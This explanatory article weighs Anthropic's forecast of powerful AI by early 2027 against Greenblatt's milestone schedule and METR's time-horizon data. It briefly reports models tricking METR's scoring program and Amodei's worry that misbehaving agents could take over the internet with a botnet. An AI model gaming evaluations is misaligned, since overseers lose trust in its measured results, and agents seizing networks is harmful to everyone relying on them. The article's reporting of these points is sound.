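# Is AI Progress in 2025 and 2026 on Track for Powerful AI by Early 2027?

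## What did Anthropic forecast, and what would count as success?

Anthropic develops Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can write, reason and produce code. In March 2025 the company told the United States government that it expected "powerful AI" within about two years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses the term for a system that outperforms Nobel laureates in most fields, works alone for days or weeks at a time, and runs in millions of copies. Most people in the field would call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a term Amodei dislikes.

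AI companies often talk about building such systems but seldom name a date. Anthropic forecast them for late 2026 or early 2027. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk, examined that forecast in detail in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* in November 2025, and knew of no other developer with an official one. OpenAI had just announced an internal goal of automated AI research by March 2028, which is narrower. As of December 2026, Anthropic's window is open and has some months left. Whether progress is on track depends a good deal on which version of the forecast is used, since Amodei and Anthropic stated it in at least three ways.

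### How confident was the forecast?

The first forecast was also the mildest. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on the good that AI might do, Amodei (2024) wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but that it might also take much longer. He then set timing aside and spent the rest of the essay on what would happen once powerful AI arrived.

The White House then asked for advice on a national AI plan. In its submission of 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Near the top of the same document, it wrote much more bluntly, "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration." The administration's term ends in January 2029.

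Anthropic worded its forecast most strongly in the blog post announcing the submission, where it wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It credited this expectation to *Machines of Loving Grace*, although Amodei had written nothing so firm there. The blog post also shortened the window, so a system that arrived in November 2027 would be late by the blog post's forecast but still on time by the submission's.

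Anthropic's wording leaves unclear how likely it thought this was. "Could" fits almost any probability worth mentioning, though Greenblatt took it to mean a substantial chance, perhaps more than 25%. "We expect" normally means more likely than not. The sentence about the administration sounds to him like about 80% by January 2029. That would leave a fair chance for mid-2027, though a forecaster could believe that and still give mid-2027 only 25%. Greenblatt settled on about 50% as Anthropic's forecast for powerful AI by early 2027, which is reasonable given that the company used both "could" and "expect" in the same month. On that reading, a miss would be only limited evidence that Anthropic forecast badly, because half of all well-judged 50% forecasts fail.

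It is also unclear how many people at Anthropic shared this view. Jack Clark, a co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that something like the forecast still stood. Greenblatt knew of nobody at the company besides Clark and Amodei who expected powerful AI so soon, although he thought many there expected it only somewhat later.

### What is "powerful AI"?

Amodei's definition has several parts, and a system needs all of them.

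The most quoted requirement is that the system be "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", which Amodei said include biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. His examples include proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and building difficult software from scratch. Because the requirement covers "most" fields, a model that excelled only in mathematics would meet only part of it.

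The system can also use text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet to do whatever a remote worker does, including ordering materials, directing experiments and giving people instructions. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment or robots through a computer. Amodei also required that it do all this with more skill than the most capable humans in the world. In the March 2025 texts, Anthropic required only the ability to navigate these interfaces and intellectual abilities "matching or exceeding" those of Nobel laureates, so the forecast is easier to defend in this government version.

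Powerful AI is also autonomous. It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and complete it, asking for clarification when needed, as a good employee would. A model that works this way is called an agent. It takes a step with a tool such as a code editor or web browser, checks the result, decides on the next step, and repeats this until it judges the task finished, whereas a chatbot produces one reply and waits. Early agents lost track of the task after a few minutes, so the length of task an agent can manage has become a common measure of progress. Greenblatt pointed out that Amodei's "weeks" could mean the time a skilled person would need for the task or the time the AI itself spends on it. The second meaning sets a much higher bar, because an AI that works many times faster than a person gets through far more in a week. Researchers mostly measure the first, which they call the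 time horizon.

The last part is scale. The computers that trained the model can run millions of copies of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except where it has to wait for the physical world or slower software. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or together. A million copies at ten times human speed would do the work of ten million people, and more if they also ran on nights and weekends. Amodei summarizes the whole definition as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Anthropic repeated that phrase in the submission but left the number of copies and their speed out of its list of properties.

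Greenblatt considered and rejected the idea that "powerful AI" covers a range of capability, with Amodei's essay describing only the middle or top. On that reading, a system at the bottom of the range might satisfy the forecast but fall short of the essay's description. Greenblatt argued that Anthropic gave the government much the same description alongside the date, and would have misled its readers if it had meant something weaker. Amodei has not weakened the definition since, and reprinted the 2024 version almost word for word in January 2026.

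### From a definition to three tests

Researchers usually compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In SWE-bench, for example, a model receives real bug reports from public software projects and has to change the code so that the tests for each bug pass. Anyone can rerun a benchmark on the next model and see whether the score is higher. But benchmark builders need tasks they can mark, so they favour short ones with clear answers. The best models also often reach the top of the scale within a year or two.

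Very little of Amodei's definition can be checked against an answer key; writing an extremely good novel, for example, cannot. Amodei largely acknowledged this difficulty in *We are near the end of the exponential*, a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said his one fundamental doubt was about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery on the scale of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. He was nearly certain that skill at verifiable tasks would carry over to the rest, and said Anthropic already saw a good deal of this.

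Greenblatt therefore asked a different question: what work could a system that fits the definition take over completely? He came up with three kinds.

**AI research and development.** AI R&D is the work of making better models. People write and repair the software that trains them, choose which ideas to try, run experiments on expensive chips and interpret the results. AI R&D automation means that AI does some or all of this work. Amodei gave Patel a scale for software engineering with four levels: AI writes 90% of the lines of code, AI writes all of them, AI does 90% of the whole job, which includes setting up machines, testing features and writing memos, and AI does the whole job. He said Anthropic had already passed the first level, which he called a very weak criterion.

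Greenblatt's test is at the far end of such a scale and covers research as well as engineering. With a given supply of chips and data, AI must be able to advance AI by itself at least about as fast as human staff would. A laboratory would pass if all its researchers and engineers stopped working and its models kept improving at roughly the same rate as before. The AI could still occasionally consult a human about priorities.

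In most relevant fields, AI could take over nearly all the scientific research that people can do remotely at any one company or laboratory, once it had the background it needed. At a drug company, AI would read the literature, design experiments, analyse the data and decide what to do next, while technicians or robots still handled the samples. It would not have to do this for every company at once, because there may not be enough chips.

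**Remote office work.** AI could do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs, or parts of jobs. The number of chips would limit the scale here too, but Greenblatt guessed from the "millions of instances" that AI could do more than a quarter of this work in America at once, if its owners used it for that and the law allowed it.

Greenblatt inferred these tests as an outsider, and he was sceptical of the forecast, giving it about a 6% chance of coming true. He invited Anthropic to correct him. His weakest inference is from individuals to organisations. A company contains many kinds of mind, and "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" might promise only one kind, copied many times. AI could then fill any single post but still need a lot of human help to run a research department. Greenblatt set this reading aside because it fits badly with "a country of geniuses", and that seems right for the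 essay. The essay's wording seems to support the office-work test well, since a remote job consists of tasks done through a screen, and Amodei describes a system that does those tasks better than the best humans. The milder list that Anthropic sent to the government supports the test less strongly.

### The July 2027 cut-off

Greenblatt took "early 2027" to mean the first third of the year, then extended it to the first half to be generous to the forecasters. If AI plainly can't do any of the three kinds of work at the start of July 2027, the forecast has clearly failed.

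This rule covers clear failure but not partial success. Success would require all three abilities, because Greenblatt derived each of them from the definition. A system that ran AI research without people but failed at a month of an ordinary accountant's work would meet one test, and the two sides could argue for a long time about whether that was enough. He expected AI R&D to be the easiest to judge, at least for people inside the companies, who will automate their own work as soon as they can. In other professions, AI may need time to learn the specifics of a job and employers need time to adopt it, so even a capable system might have had little visible effect by July.

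An unreleased model would count, because Anthropic wrote that powerful AI would "emerge" and that someone would build it, but did not promise that customers could buy it. If a company finished training such a system in the spring of 2027 and kept it for its own research, the forecast would be true even if the public couldn't know. This makes the forecast harder for outsiders to refute, and there might not be enough evidence to judge it in July 2027. Greenblatt expected a developer to release the system, or something close to it, fairly soon afterward, and thought that disclosures could provide strong evidence even without a release.

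### How the date has moved since

In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away" but could also be considerably further off. Later in the essay, he asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses appearing around 2027.

A month later, Patel asked Amodei directly about the late-2026 forecast. Amodei put the chance of a country of geniuses within ten years at 90%. He also had what he called a hunch, at about 50/50, that it would arrive in one to two years, "maybe more like one to three", and said he would not be surprised to be off by a year or two. These odds imply a lower chance for the original forecast, because if there is an even chance by February 2028, the chance before July 2027 must be less than half.

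Patel also asked why a company with such beliefs was not buying every chip it could get. Amodei answered that a company would go bankrupt if it ordered computing power for a country of geniuses in mid-2027 and the country of geniuses arrived in mid-2028 instead. Anthropic was therefore not staking its survival on when the technology would arrive. Amodei was more uncertain about how fast customers would adopt and pay for the technology than about the technology itself.

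In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) tied the forecast to scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power. Amodei wrote that powerful AI is likely if these laws hold "for only a year or two longer".

| Statement | Strength | Dates it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | could | 2026 at the earliest, no end date |
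| Anthropic, submission, March 2025 | could | late 2026 or 2027 at the earliest |
| Anthropic, blog post, March 2025 | expect | late 2026 to early 2027 |
| Amodei, January 2026 | could | January 2027 to January 2028 at the earliest |
| Amodei to Patel, February 2026 | about even odds | February 2027 to February 2028, maybe 2029 |
| Amodei, June 2026 | likely, if scaling holds | June 2027 to June 2028 |

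Amodei has continued to forecast powerful AI within a year or two, so the forecast date has moved later. He has not simply retreated, because his confidence rose over the same months, from "could" to "likely". But his June estimate barely overlaps with the blog post's window. The estimate's range starts a few weeks before Greenblatt's cut-off, and most of it falls after.

In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it had become better at building its successors. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that AI was surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain" and proposed legal speed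 limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one.

Full recursive self-improvement is very close to what Greenblatt's AI R&D test describes. If the companies choose to hold back from it, the forecast could fail for that reason, and a judge in July 2027 would have to decide whether the laboratories lacked the ability or declined to use it. At present they are holding back very little. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found this offer inadequate almost beyond comment. Anthropic's commercial plans also discourage holding back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's filing for its public share sale and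 concluded that "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, is the core of its business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

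## What would AI have to achieve during 2026?

July 2027 is late to find out whether powerful AI has arrived, since governments and companies would want to prepare well before then. Greenblatt therefore looked for earlier predictions, ideally ones that Anthropic believed and he didn't, so that events in 2026 could show whose view was more accurate. He found only one dated prediction from Anthropic, about the share of code that AI would write, and worked out the rest of a schedule himself.

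### The share of code written by AI

Four days after Anthropic sent its submission to the White House, Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) that he expected AI to be writing 90% of code in three to six months. In twelve months, it might be writing "essentially all of the code". He said human programmers would still decide what a program was for, how to design it and whether the design was secure.

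The prediction's six-month window ended in September 2025. In October, Amodei told Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was true on many teams but "not uniformly".

In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Greenblatt estimated, partly from talking to Anthropic employees, that AI wrote about half of the lines Anthropic merged into its shared code. A minority of teams had reached 90%. The company-wide share is probably closer to 90% than 50% if one also counts single-use scripts, but people don't usually include those when they talk about how much code an engineer has written. He judged the prediction false, even on the generous reading that Amodei meant only Anthropic.

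For the software industry as a whole, the prediction was further off. The Information asked Claude to grade it, and Claude gave it an F, estimating that AI wrote 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, but the true figure would have to be more than three times as high for the prediction to be right.

Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic would reach 90% between 9 and 15 months after Amodei spoke. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that at 14 months Claude was writing "more than 80%" of merged code, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Amodei had told Patel three months earlier that the company had already passed 90%, so he may have been counting differently. On the published figure, Amodei was right about the direction, but progress took at least twice as long as he predicted. He was also wrong about "essentially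 all" code by March 2026, though he had said only that this "may" happen.

Even a correct prediction of AI's share of code would have been weak evidence about powerful AI, because nobody knows how to convert that share into a gain in speed. AI makes code easy to produce, so people ask for a lot of low-value code they would never have written by hand, and AI's share rises much faster than useful output. In autumn 2025, when Claude was probably writing most of Anthropic's committed code, the company's staff estimated their own speed-up at only 20% to 40%. The number of lines is a poor measure for the same reason. Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

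### Working back from March 2027

A better test is to suppose that the forecast is right and ask what would have to happen first. Greenblatt did this in a post for Redwood Research. He assumed that powerful AI would finish training at the start of March 2027, and that progress until then would be fairly smooth, without one huge breakthrough.

Greenblatt took the order of events from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a well-known scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, has its models take over more and more of its research until they are improving themselves. His understanding was that Amodei expected something similar. He also thought powerful AI was very unlikely to arrive by early 2027 unless AI was greatly speeding up its own development, so some part of the scenario would have to be right for that timeline to hold.

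In the scenario, OpenBrain's models pass several milestones. A superhuman coder can do the work of the company's best engineers, only faster and in many copies. A superhuman AI researcher can do the same for all AI research, and a superhuman remote worker can do it for practically any job done on a computer. Greenblatt judged that powerful AI is more capable than the superhuman AI researcher and somewhat less capable than the superhuman remote worker, so he placed it halfway between them. The scenario reaches that point in September 2027, six months too late for the early-2027 schedule.

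Real progress was also behind the story. Kokotajlo and his co-authors had AI research running about 1.25 times as fast by October 2025 thanks to AI, whereas Greenblatt's estimate was 1.1 times or lower. He concluded that the world in October 2025 was roughly where the scenario had been in June 2025, four months behind. From June 2025 to September 2027, the scenario takes 27 months. Taking off the six months and the four leaves 17:

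(27 − 10) / 27 ≈ 0.63

Everything therefore had to happen in about 60% of the time. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives six months before the halfway point. At 60%, that gap shrinks to about three and a half months, which puts the automation of engineering in late 2026. Greenblatt filled in the earlier dates by hand, assuming that progress would speed up over time, and admitted to being "a bit opinionated" about the details. The end of the schedule follows from this arithmetic, but the figures for March, June and September 2026 depend much more on his judgement.

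| Date | Speed of research engineers | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (starting point) | 1.3x | Usually completes tasks of about an hour and a half |
| March 2026 | 1.8x | Usually completes day-long tasks |
| June 2026 | almost 3x | Usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | about 5x | Usually completes tasks of many months, and 90% of those that take a few weeks |
| December 2026 | – | Does all or nearly all research engineering |
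| February 2027 | – | Does all or nearly all AI R&D |
| March 2027 | – | Meets the definition of powerful AI |

Research engineers build and run the software that trains and tests models. A speed of 2x means that AI is as valuable to the company as if all of them did this work twice as fast, including meetings and design. Their output might not double, because experiments also need chips. A task's length is the time it would take a decent engineer who has the right skills but no special knowledge of the task. "Usually" means on more than half of a random sample of the company's own engineering tasks. These tasks are messier than those in a benchmark. Greenblatt guessed that AI's time horizon on them was about half of what METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures on its test tasks.

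He gave examples of the work he had in mind. In March, AI can usually make the company's training code significantly more efficient, matching what an expert could do in a few days. By June, when told to write software that runs DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model, efficiently on Amazon's Trainium chips, it usually delivers something ready for use. In September, with a bit of management, it does the job of a junior research engineer, although it still fails at many tasks that only the best engineers could finish in a week. The compiler for the programming language Rust is a very large program that turns Rust code into machine instructions, and in October or November, AI can rewrite it from scratch in another language with similar performance.

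The schedule requires much faster growth after March 2026. To grow from an hour and a half in October 2025 to a working day in March 2026, task length has to double about every two months. Between March and June it has to double more than three times, or slightly faster than once a month, and then keep up about that pace through the summer. For comparison, in June 2026 Anthropic put the measured doubling time at roughly four months, down from seven.

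This was not an extreme version of the forecast, because anyone who gives powerful AI an even chance by early 2027 must think it could well come sooner. Greenblatt estimated that such a person should have put more than 25% on it arriving before October 2026.

### What Greenblatt expected instead

Greenblatt expected progress to be three to four times slower than on the schedule. He thought December 2026 would look much like March on the schedule, with engineers about 1.75 times as fast and AI typically managing tasks of nearly a day. He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, which already included some deference to people such as Amodei who expected it soon.

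His main reason was that, on the trend in METR's data, AI would be able to complete 16-hour test tasks half the time by the end of 2026, and three-hour tasks 80% of the time, which is very far from doing all of a company's engineering. He thought beating the trend by enough would probably require a new algorithm that made progress much faster, and breakthroughs of that size seemed to come about once a decade. He also expected the last steps to powerful AI to be slow, so even if AI fully automated engineering by the end of 2026, he thought powerful AI by early 2027 would be less likely than not.

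Greenblatt had some sympathy for the objection that someone might reasonably expect another eighteen months to be enough. Eighteen months earlier, AI could barely work as a software agent, and now it was decent at many kinds of software work. Every benchmark anyone named seemed likely to saturate within a year or two. Someone who had watched this might also distrust a trend line that researchers had been using for only a short time. So he allowed a 15% chance that AI would make engineers more than ten times as fast by the end of 2026.

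He also wrote down in advance how he would change his mind. If AI made engineers about 3x as fast in June 2026 and usually completed tasks of several weeks, he would raise his chance of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to about 15%. He would give it 25% by mid-2028 and 50% by the start of 2031. So the forecast could be exactly on schedule in June and he would still think it very unlikely to come true. Most of the progress it predicts comes after June. AI that manages two-week tasks would have nine months left to take over engineering, then all of AI research, and then most other fields.

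He thought that 2026 going as he expected would "pretty dramatically falsify" Anthropic's view, and that the company should then say so. If progress fell between his expectation and the schedule, he would move his own dates earlier, and Anthropic should probably move its dates later.

Progress by spring 2026 fell in between. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt estimated that AI was making engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast at the start of April, compared with 1.8 on the schedule. He also estimated that Anthropic's best internal model matched a typical engineer on tasks of about five hours, compared with a full day on the schedule. The March milestone was still close, because he was now comparing AI with engineers who already knew that part of the code, and an outsider might well need a day for the same tasks. Later in April, after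 Anthropic had announced a stronger model called Claude Mythos Preview, he raised his estimate for engineering to about 1.75x, the figure he had expected for December. He gave the new estimate in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and did not believe the much higher figure in the title, which came from Anthropic's staff.

Greenblatt moved his dates earlier, while Amodei's drifted later. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt wrote that he had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025 and now expected it to be faster. He raised his estimate of the chance of full AI R&D automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

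### Is it a fair test of Anthropic?

Anthropic never endorsed *AI 2027*, and even Kokotajlo and colleagues, who wrote it, thought its dates were on the early side. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, but that their medians, the dates by which they gave it an even chance, were somewhat later. A median can fall after the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Greenblatt made this already fast scenario faster. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers was mid-2028, about a year and a half after the schedule automates engineering. The schedule is still fair, because a company that forecasts powerful AI for early 2027 has to expect faster progress than *AI 2027* describes.

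Assuming smooth progress seems reasonable for Amodei, who bases his forecasts on steady exponential trends. He told Patel that AI had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two". But an error of that size is about as long as Greenblatt's entire 17-month schedule. In March 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, with 70% or 80% confidence, that models as intelligent as Nobel laureates were two, three or maybe four years away. March 2027 is the beginning of that range.

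The speeds in the table are a weaker test than the task lengths. Greenblatt chose larger speed-ups than he would expect from AI at each level, because he thought Anthropic expected them. He acknowledged that the company might expect a smaller speed-up and a smaller gap between automated engineering and powerful AI. If so, engineers working only twice as fast in the summer of 2026 would not be strong evidence against the forecast.

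AI has also reached the milestones out of order. The schedule puts huge software projects that are easy to check, such as the Rust compiler, in October or November 2026, after AI can already do months of ordinary engineering. By April, Redwood Research reported that AI could often do projects of this kind that would take people months or years. Greenblatt set AI to work on two that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years, and it completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each. It could test its own work and keep fixing whatever failed, which made up for a lot of bad judgement. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, it was still limited to work that would take people hours. Greenblatt had expected AI to manage easily checked projects about 4 times as long as METR's test tasks, but the difference was about 20 times. Success on these projects is therefore poor evidence that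 AI will reach the other milestones on time.

Finally, the schedule could stretch from 17 months to 20, because a system that finished training in late June 2027 would still meet Greenblatt's cut-off. If every step stretches in proportion, the automation of engineering moves to February 2027, so a laboratory that still needs its engineers in December 2026 could still be on schedule. But the September milestone moves only to November 2026. By then, AI would have to make research engineers about five times as fast and usually complete tasks that would take them many months.

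## How long are the tasks that AI agents can complete?

Greenblatt could set milestones in hours and weeks because METR had already found a way to measure AI ability in those units. In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker et al., 2025) proposed rating a model by how long skilled people take to do the tasks it can complete. A score of 70% on a benchmark means little to anyone who hasn't seen the questions, but most people have some idea of what a good engineer can do in an hour or a week.

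### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they try to finish each task as fast as they can. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can mark the results. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the current set has 228 tasks, which range from looking up a fact to jobs of about 30 hours. About four people usually try each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. For 29% of the tasks, too few people succeeded or the timings were unusable, so METR uses an expert's estimate instead.

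Next, METR gives the same tasks to an AI model, along with software that lets it use tools. The model tries each task six times. Reviewers look for runs where it tricked the scoring program instead of doing the task, and correct those scores. METR ignores how long the model takes, though the model is typically several times faster than a person.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task and p is the model's chance of completing it, the curve is

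ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

A more capable model has a higher α, while β sets how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero. When p is 80%, it is ln 4. Solving for t gives the two time horizons that METR reports:

50% horizon = 2^(α / β)

80% horizon = 2^((α − ln 4) / β)

For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, lists its 80% horizon as only 25 minutes. These two figures determine the curve. With t in minutes, α is about 4.0 and β about 0.57, so GPT-5 had roughly a one in four chance of completing an eight-hour task.

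Near its 50% horizon, a model tends to succeed consistently at some tasks and fail consistently at others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern in their data on 26 models. When a model tried a task several times, all the attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if each attempt had been independent. A company therefore can't make a model with a 50% success rate reliable just by running it again.

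The people METR times are also new to the task, like a freelancer in the first week of a job, so an engineer who already knew the code would be faster. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its measurements, warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's daily work.

### The results so far

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon (95% confidence interval) |
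|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) |

The horizons lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same space, so METR summarizes progress as a doubling time. This figure depends on the years included. In Time Horizon 1.1, the version of the test METR introduced in January 2026, the doubling time is about 196 days over the long run and 131 days since 2023. METR's graph for 2024 to 2026 shows 105 days.

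The doubling times are more trustworthy than the horizon estimates for recent models. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, appeared to have more than twice its horizon, but its true horizon could plausibly be anywhere from under a working day to more than a week and a half. The range for Mythos Preview falls entirely within the range for Opus 4.6, so these measurements alone are weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better.

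### Where the trend leads by 2027

Starting from 12 hours in early February 2026, there are 389 days until the start of March 2027, when powerful AI would finish training on Greenblatt's schedule. With a doubling time of 131 days, that is almost three doublings:

12 × 2^(389 / 131) ≈ 94 hours

This is a little over two working weeks. Greenblatt's 50% discount for the messier tasks inside an AI company reduces it to 47 hours.

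| Doubling time | METR's tasks, March 2027 | Inside a company, March 2027 | METR's tasks, July 2027 | Inside a company, July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 48 hours | 24 hours | 73 hours | 37 hours |
| 131 days | 94 hours | 47 hours | 179 hours | 90 hours |
| 105 days | 156 hours | 78 hours | 350 hours | 175 hours |

Even with the fastest doubling time and Greenblatt's generous July cut-off, AI would usually complete tasks of about a month inside a company, but the schedule required tasks of many months by September 2026. If "many months" means six, or about 1,000 working hours, then the length of the tasks AI could complete had to grow from an hour and a half to 1,000 hours in the eleven months after October 2025, doubling about every five weeks. That is three times as fast as any rate METR has reported. The equivalent on METR's tasks would be about 2,000 hours, which the trend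 reaches in March 2028 if the doubling time is 105 days, or in autumn 2028 if it is 131 days.

This gap remains even if Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 66 hours, the top of its uncertainty interval. A doubling time of 131 days would then give about 520 hours by March 2027. Halving that for work inside a company leaves about 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks.

The trend looks better for Anthropic under Amodei's definition, which requires a system that can work alone on tasks lasting "hours, days, or weeks". A 50% horizon of two working weeks in March 2027 would literally meet this requirement, at least for software tasks with clear instructions. But a model that fails half of such tasks is not much like the good employee Amodei describes. METR's best 80% horizon in early 2026 was about 1 hour and 10 minutes, a tenth of its best 50% horizon. If that ratio stays the same, the 80% horizon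 in March 2027 will be about nine hours.

### Why METR ran out of long tasks

METR can only measure the task length at which a model succeeds half the time if its tests include tasks that the model often fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, but Opus 4.6 came out within weeks and could do many of these.

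At that point, a few tasks largely determine where the fitted curve crosses 50%. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, added in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR has to guess human completion times more often for its longest tasks. She did not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally. METR had first published about 14.5 hours for this model, but found a statistical mistake in March and lowered the figure by almost a fifth. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It then added no new models for months, although several came out.

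Writing longer tasks to fix this is hard. Someone has to design a job that takes an expert several weeks and that a program can grade. Several experts would then have to spend those weeks doing it, and some would fail. The task also has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand copies of the model could each do one. METR wants long tasks that are more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals another fault and makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

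### What METR found in November 2026

METR published its replacement on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and relied mostly on estimates of how long people would need for them. It also added open-ended tasks that depend on judgement, where people have to grade the results.

The trend continued on the longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 110 days. This is close to what the older measurements predicted. A task length of 12 hours in February, doubling every 131 days, would reach 40 hours in the second half of September, and GPT-6 Astra was out by then. The match is less impressive than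 it looks, because a 40-hour estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. But an error of that size matters little for the schedule, which required tasks about 50 times as long by September.

The models did much worse on judgement. In one task, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations for its own research. METR's staff scored the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports some progress in designing evaluations. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier was "clearly below the bar".

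These results bear on Amodei's one fundamental doubt, whether skill at tasks that are easy to check carries over to tasks that aren't. Designing an evaluation is also ordinary work for an AI researcher, so an AI that can't do it would have trouble running a laboratory's research alone. But METR has far too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, said that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Models went from clearly below the bar to borderline in a year, which is fast, but nobody knows how much more they must improve before METR's staff would use their designs.

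### How much can the chart bear?

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly post the chart, often implying that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR itself has rejected that reading. Its tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are cleaner than most paid work, which involves other people and goals that no program can score. When METR looked at other fields, it found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A forecast about "most relevant fields" therefore needs evidence from many more fields.

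Even for software, METR treats the human times as exact, although they are rough averages of a few attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the horizons with this uncertainty included. METR leaves out people who tried and failed, which makes hard tasks look quicker than they are. Counting those failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's testers as a group also differed in speed from typical professionals by as much as individual people differ from each other, every horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 94-hour horizon for March 2027 could then be anywhere from 41 to 216 hours.

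The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same number shifts the line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the long tasks would look too short, and AI would be improving faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and asked METR for the data.

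UC Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian questioned the assumption in METR's formula that every doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve, fitted it to all the models at once, and tested it on tasks left out of the fitting. Their version predicted success better than METR's on all 12 of their measures.

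Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly any more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. A model whose time horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons grew tenfold. Models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range in the years after GPT-4, so some of the growth in their horizons during those years took little improvement in ability.

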